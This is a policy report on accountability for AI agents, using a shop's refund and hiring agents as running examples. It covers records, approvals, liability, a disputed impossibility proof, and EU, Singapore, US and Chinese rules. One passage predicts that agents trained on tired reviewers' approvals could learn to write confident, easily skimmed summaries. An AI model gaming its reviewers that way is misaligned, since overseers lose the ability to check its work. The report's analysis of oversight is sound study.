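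Starting a new run after a crash doesn't work if the agent had already requested a payment, because the new run may pay again and the owner couldn't tell whether the manager had agreed to both payments. The shop therefore needs to keep records of unfinished payments and unused approvals, but not necessarily the whole conversation.

Durable state alone also can't prove that the resumed run was the authorized one. Khan's tests showed that LangGraph could save a manager's changed answer and still act on the old one. To check, the owner would have to compare the stored approval with the payment, which again requires a record.

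### Compensation without an explanation

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. Suppose a shop's agent charges $500 to a customer's card when it should have refunded that amount. The customer's bank statement shows the charge, and under strict liability the shop would owe the money whether or not it had kept a log. Detailed records therefore aren't necessary if compensation is the only goal. Strict liability would also give the shop an incentive to prevent harm, which is the main reason Shavit and colleagues want accountability.

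Records still matter when the victim doesn't know about the harm or can't trace it. A customer whose address the agent sent to a stranger, for example, has no bank statement showing the error. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each agent an identifier linked to its user, which other parties could demand before a financial transaction. They would keep it optional in many other circumstances to limit surveillance. Even after paying for the harm, the owner also needs records to decide whether to fix the software, retrain the manager or complain to a supplier.

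How much evidence a forum needs depends on whom it wants to hold to account. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to determine who did what. Bovens describes four ways around it, all developed for public bodies but easy to apply to the shop:

| Who answers | In the shop | Evidence about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| The organization | The shop answers as a company | Little |
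| The person at the top | The owner answers to outsiders, then questions the manager | Little at first, more inside the shop |
| Any member of the group | The bank picks any employee | Only that the person works there |
| Each person for their own part | The manager answers for the approval and the developer for the code | A detailed record |

Bovens considers the third option unfair in most cases because it ignores differences in what people did. The fourth is the fairest to individuals and needs the most evidence. An owner who wants to discipline the manager for a double payment should first be able to rule out a software fault.

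### Records that nobody reads

If the shop keeps a perfect log that no one reads, the log alone holds nobody to account under Bovens' definition, because no one asks a question or passes judgment. The log can still matter before anyone reads it, because managers who know that an auditor may examine their decisions have a reason to take care. A possible penalty can matter in the same way, even if the forum never imposes it. The log only has this effect if the auditor has access, knows what to look for and can act on what they find.

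Different readers also need different records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that auditors should see the versions of the rules, the agent's permissions and any checks that someone overrode. A person affected by an action should see the action, the reason given for it, the company responsible and how to get a remedy. For the customer with the wrong charge, that might fit on one page. The complete log would be useless to that customer and would expose other customers' information. When several companies' agents work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping the records coherent.

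### Blame for the person who clicked

An approval can make accountability worse by directing blame at the wrong person. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Shavit and colleagues cite Elish's work when they warn about this outcome. They also note that a human may be kept in the loop for reasons other than reliability, such as assigning liability.

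Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers, the organizations that deploy agents and users should share the work of oversight, but that almost all of it now falls on users. Companies tell users to check the agent's work without giving them the means to do it, and users end up approving actions "whose consequences they cannot anticipate".

Mitchell and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with use. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. A feedback loop could also form if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train models on them, because approvals from tired reviewers could train the model to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

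The evidence for the decline in skills comes partly from studies of other uses of AI, including one of brain activity during essay writing, and the feedback loop is a prediction. But Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, directly supports the weaker claim that approvals often involve little judgment.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions in a plan already under way. They agree that better logs and explanations would help, but argue that these would not solve the problem, since an explanation can be wrong or sway the reviewer, and no interface can fix a job that requires too many decisions.

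Suppose the manager had to decide on 300 refund requests in an hour, one every 12 seconds, and approved a fraudulent one. The owner shouldn't treat that approval as proof that the manager judged the refund and got it wrong. The person who set the workload has more to explain than the manager. A record could protect the manager if it showed how many requests arrived, how long each decision took and what was on the screen.

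Some of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals would produce such evidence. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which reduces the recommendation's influence and leaves a record of their reasoning. Organizations could watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge their performance.

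### A claimed proof that accountability can be impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of people and agents, no amount of auditing makes it possible to divide responsibility properly. They represent responsibility as shares and set four requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only those who helped cause an outcome get a share |
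| Foreseeability | Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could predict the outcome |
| Non-vacuity | At least one share is large enough to matter |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 100% |

The result applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a doctor reviews an agent's advice, and the agent adjusts to the doctor's response. Each agent gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of the agent's actions that its supervisor would not approve, multiplied by the degree to which the agent's beliefs are independent of the supervisor's.

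Call the lowest score among the agents in such loops *a*, and let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop. The proof has three steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of that loop, so only they can have a share.
2. Each member can foresee such an outcome with a probability of at most 1 − *a*, because they can't predict the agents' independent choices. The shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*).
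3. The shares must add up to 1. That is impossible if *n*(1 − *a*) is less than 1, which happens when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. At a score of 0.70, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, so at least 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

None of the paper's three starting examples crosses the threshold. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a group of trading agents scores 0.621, both below the required 0.67, and a government system has no feedback loop. The trading group crosses the threshold only after Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its autonomy. The numbers are invented, and the test on 3,000 computer-generated groups checks that the formulas agree with one another. It doesn't show that any real group crosses the threshold.

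For a loop of one manager and one refund agent, the threshold is 0.5, so the product can exceed it only if both numbers are above 0.5. The manager would have to disapprove of more than half of the agent's actions, and most shops would switch the agent off long before that.

The foreseeability requirement is also very strong. Suppose a driver runs a red light with a 5% chance of causing a crash, and a crash follows. The driver could bear at most 5% of the responsibility, and most of it would belong to nobody, even though no AI was involved. Few courts would accept that result. To show that a fair division exists below the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 100%, an assumption that fails in the red-light case.

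Step 2 has a problem with common outcomes too. If a trading group loses money on 95% of days, everyone in it can predict a loss with high confidence, however little they know about one another's reasoning.

The conclusion that audits can't help holds only if autonomy stays fixed. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that transparency lowers the autonomy score by bringing the agent's and supervisor's beliefs closer together, which can move a group below the threshold. An approval point that blocks unwanted actions should also lower the score, but a log that someone reads only afterward wouldn't change it.

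Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can belong to a group, and they note that courts already hold several defendants jointly liable for harm that can't be divided among them. Bovens' first option, in which the organization answers as a whole, has the same effect. It also avoids giving shares of responsibility to AI agents, as the model oddly does. If the refund agent holds a share, the customer has no one to question or collect money from for that share.

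## What laws, standards and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs and human oversight for some AI systems. Those duties haven't started as of December 5, 2026, and they won't apply to the shop's refund agent. Singapore and the United States rely mainly on voluntary guidance for agents, while China has built a national system for identifying them.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

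The duties on logs and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can fall into this category. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Or it can have a use listed in the act's Annex III. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, those uses fall under biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

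Refunding a coffee machine isn't on the list, which is typical of AI uses. The European Commission (2025) repeated an estimate, made at the time of the original proposal, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all. The refund agent does face one requirement, because it talks to customers. Since August 2, 2026, according to the industry foundation AAIF, the provider of such an agent has had to make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious.

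If the shop also uses an agent that reads job applications, scores the applicants and emails the rejections, that agent is high-risk because evaluating job candidates is an Annex III use. The company that sells it is the provider, the shop is the deployer, and each has its own duties. Dividing the work among several agents wouldn't change the classification. Enzai, which sells AI governance software, quotes a passage in the draft guidelines that extends it to agents whose "linked actions" together serve a high-risk purpose.

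General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their classification depends on the purpose the provider describes. Under the draft guidelines, an agent advertised for any office task counts as high-risk if the provider doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, particularly when those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material shows the agent ranking applicants. If the provider did consistently rule out hiring, a business that used the agent for it anyway could take on the provider's duties. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

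The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission argues that existing definitions already cover them, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports that an official advisory forum discussed agents in November as one possible topic for future work.

### Later dates and missing standards

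The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. It didn't change the wording of the articles on logs and oversight.

The EU said it postponed the date because technical standards and national authorities were late, and keeping the old date risked significantly increasing companies' costs. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially adopted for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised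 standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

No harmonised standard yet specifies what a provider's log should contain. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was in draft in 2025. Once published, it would give companies the presumption of compliance only if it were also adopted as a harmonised standard in the EU.

Logs are probably a small part of the cost, since Shah and Kathrotia's entries took up so little space. Most companies will spend much more on assigning trained people to watch a system and documenting that they do.

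If the hiring agent is on the market before December 2, 2027, it is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. Further copies of the same version are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A vendor that replaces the underlying model every few months may soon lose the exemption, but regulators or courts will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

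### What the hiring agent has to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the system goes on sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

A useful log for the hiring agent would show which application led to which score, the versions of the model and the instructions, each rejection email, and any decision that a person reversed. Article 12 doesn't list any of these. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention protecting logs from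 later changes either, so it doesn't require a hash chain.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy the article when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which such logs don't record. This is sound engineering advice but less certain as a reading of the law, because lawmakers required the names of human reviewers for biometric systems and could have done the same for other systems.

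### Who has to be able to stop it

*Article 14*, in the Commission's edition, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. For the hiring agent, the abilities it lists could mean:

| What the overseer must be able to do | In the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | See that applicants with career breaks are getting unusually low scores |
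| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Get training and reminders not to accept a score just because the agent gave it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 62 is based on |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Put a rejected applicant back on the list |
| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | End the run without leaving half a batch of emails sent |

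Article 14 requires human approval before action only for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in law enforcement and border control. EU data protection law also restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so the shop would still have good reason to involve a person before rejecting anyone.

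The act's provision on over-reliance, which it calls automation bias, is weak. It requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, but overseers who are aware of it may still miss errors, as the low catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers suggests. A provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual meets this requirement. The requirement that oversight be effective gives a regulator a stronger basis for action, particularly if the shop has never measured how many bad scores its reviewers catch.

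The deployer must also assign oversight to suitable people. The privacy professionals' association IAPP warns that many companies will offer an organization chart as proof. IAPP recommends documenting the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what should trigger an intervention, whom to contact next, and what happened when the system went wrong. In the shop, this record would also help the manager by showing what the owner asked the manager to do.

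### Oversight at an agent's speed

If the hiring agent processes 1,000 applications in an hour, a person would need more than nine hours to review them at 33 seconds each, the pace in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. If Article 14 required a person to decide on every application, the shop would lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

The rule requires that a person be able to monitor the agent and intervene, so an organization can formally comply with an agent running at almost any speed, even if the intervention may come too late. If an agent scores about 1,000 people an hour and the overseer takes five minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will have scored another 83 people. If rejections have already gone out, the organization has to send a correction to each person affected.

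The shop can recover much of that time by holding the emails until the next morning. The overseer can then check a sample, look for patterns across groups of applicants, and discard the whole batch if necessary. Article 14 doesn't require this delay, but its rule that oversight measures should match the system's autonomy is a decent argument for it. The delay works for hiring because applicants can wait a day. An agent that controls part of a power grid may have to act within seconds, so a stop button and limits in code matter more there than a reviewer.

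### How long the logs have to last

Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. The full text, reproduced by activeMind.legal, makes an exception where other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers have a matching duty for the logs they control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, and Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum.

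The phrase "under its control" matters for agents because the shop may hold little more than the emails if the hiring agent runs on the vendor's servers. The shop and the vendor would then each have part of the record, so the shop should settle in the contract how to get the vendor's part.

Six months can be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. The act's retention rules didn't govern those tests, but a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence by then. A rejected applicant might also take longer than six months to suspect discrimination. However, the logs are full of personal data, and keeping every application for years just in case would be hard to defend. The act requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so the shop can keep logs longer if it has a reason to, such as the deadline for bringing a discrimination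 claim.

Regulators can sometimes order companies to keep more data. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises most agents that come from the same company or group as the model they run on. When the Office investigates an agent, it can demand access and explanations and order the company to retain all data the Office considers necessary. Uuk reports that the Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their general-purpose models, asking how many recent safety incidents there were, how these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterward. Companies need records to answer such questions, whether or not the high-risk rules apply.

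### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organizations define checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's actions, which is closer to an approval point than anything in Article 14. The $500 refund is an obvious candidate for such a checkpoint. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the framework also treats agent identity as a core measure, so that an organization can track each agent's behavior and establish who is accountable for it.

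*AI Identity* (2026) reports that a companion document from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency addresses impersonation by calling for a registry of trusted agents and for short-lived login tokens, so that a stolen token soon stops working. If a run waits three days for a manager's approval, the harness would need to obtain a new token before resuming, which is a convenient time to check that the agent still has its permissions.

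American work is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's cybersecurity center has published a concept paper on how identification, authentication and authorization should apply to agents, that is, how a service can tell which agent is calling, verify its identity and decide what it may do. The concept paper imposes no duties, and *AI Identity* found no federal law on AI identity as of April.

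The identity an agent uses affects what a record can prove. If the refund agent logs in with the manager's password, the payment company's records will show that the manager sent the money. If the agent has its own identity and a limited mandate, it will appear under its own name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that this also helps privacy, because an agent with a registered mandate reveals less about the person behind it than one that carries that person's full credentials. The paper reports that Estonia is testing dedicated ID codes for agents.

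### China's identity system

China has gone furthest toward a national system. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a design in which a business can check that a verified person or company stands behind an agent without learning who it is. Suppose a stranger's agent orders 40 coffee machines from a shop in China, and the payment turns out to be fraudulent:

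1. Before using the agent, its owner proved their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry knows the name. It gave the State Information Center, a different government body, a reference number without the name.
2. The owner registered the agent with the center, which issued a digital credential. The center knows which agent belongs to which reference number.
3. When the agent placed the order, it presented a fresh proof made from the credential. The shop's software checked the proof and kept it, but saw no name.
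4. After the fraud, a legal authority orders the center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to match it to a person.

He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding, since neither body can identify the owner alone. They argue that monitoring, rating and restricting agents are all useful, but that a victim has someone to sue only if the agent can be reliably traced to a specific person or company. This argument is most persuasive when the agent belongs to a stranger. A customer who gets the wrong refund already knows which shop to complain to, but lacks evidence of what happened inside it.

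The dispute is over trust in the state. The separation is organizational rather than mathematical, so a government that compels both bodies can identify anyone. The center can also link all of one person's agents into an unnamed profile. He and colleagues concede both points, and accept that splitting the secret cryptographically among several parties would resist abuse better. They say nobody should deploy such a system where courts can't restrain the authority that uses it, but they don't say whether China meets that condition, which is the question critics care about most. Several of the researchers work for organizations involved in the system.

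The EU's digital identity wallet takes the opposite approach and lets users choose what to disclose each time. He and his colleagues object that this lets users disclose nothing, and that choosing each time may be impractical for an agent that makes thousands of decisions.

Linking an agent is voluntary under current law, but services can refuse agents that have no credential. The researchers described a finished system with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, and had no measurements from real use. Separately, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that China's internet regulator wants a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

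### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What must be recorded | Who must be able to intervene | How long records are kept | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events relevant to risks and monitoring; fixed contents only for remote biometric identification | Competent people assigned by the deployer | At least six months, with exceptions in other laws | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
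| EU AI Act, agents that talk to people | Nothing under this rule, which requires a notice | Nobody under this rule | No period | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Each agent's behavior and who is accountable for it | People at approval checkpoints | No binding period | No |
| NIST's work on agents | No requirements yet | No requirements yet | No requirements yet | No |
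| China's agent-identity system | Proof that a verified person or company stands behind a call, where a service asks for it | A legal authority can trace the owner | Services keep the proofs for later audits or legal action | No, linking is voluntary |

### What the rules leave to developers

A company could follow the EU's articles on logs and oversight and still have many of the failures that Khan, Li and others measured. Article 14 requires a safe stop, but neither it nor Article 12 covers how to restart. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults and mentions backup plans, but it has no rule against repeating an action after a crash. If the hiring agent restarts from an old checkpoint and sends 200 applicants a second, different answer, a regulator would have to argue from the general wording.

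The two articles specify even less about approvals. They don't set how many actions one approval covers, when it expires, or what happens if the approver loses their authority during a pause. China's system handles the related problem of withdrawing an agent's credential well. Services check a new proof on each call that needs one, so the withdrawal takes effect at the next check. But the credential only shows who is responsible for the agent, not whether a manager approved a $500 payment. If a double click sent that payment twice, both payments would carry a valid proof. An agent can also share its key with agents it starts, and the proof then can't show which of them acted.

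Suppose the shop tells the hiring agent to ignore career breaks, but compaction drops the instruction from its context halfway through the applications. Article 12 doesn't mention summaries or instructions, but it does require logs that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk. A provider that knows its summaries lose instructions would struggle to explain why the loss wasn't relevant, and more so as research like Wang and colleagues' becomes better known.

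The Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and 26, which could resolve some of these questions before December 2027. Until then, a developer who wants the hiring agent to restart safely and use each approval only once has to write those requirements into the contract or the code.
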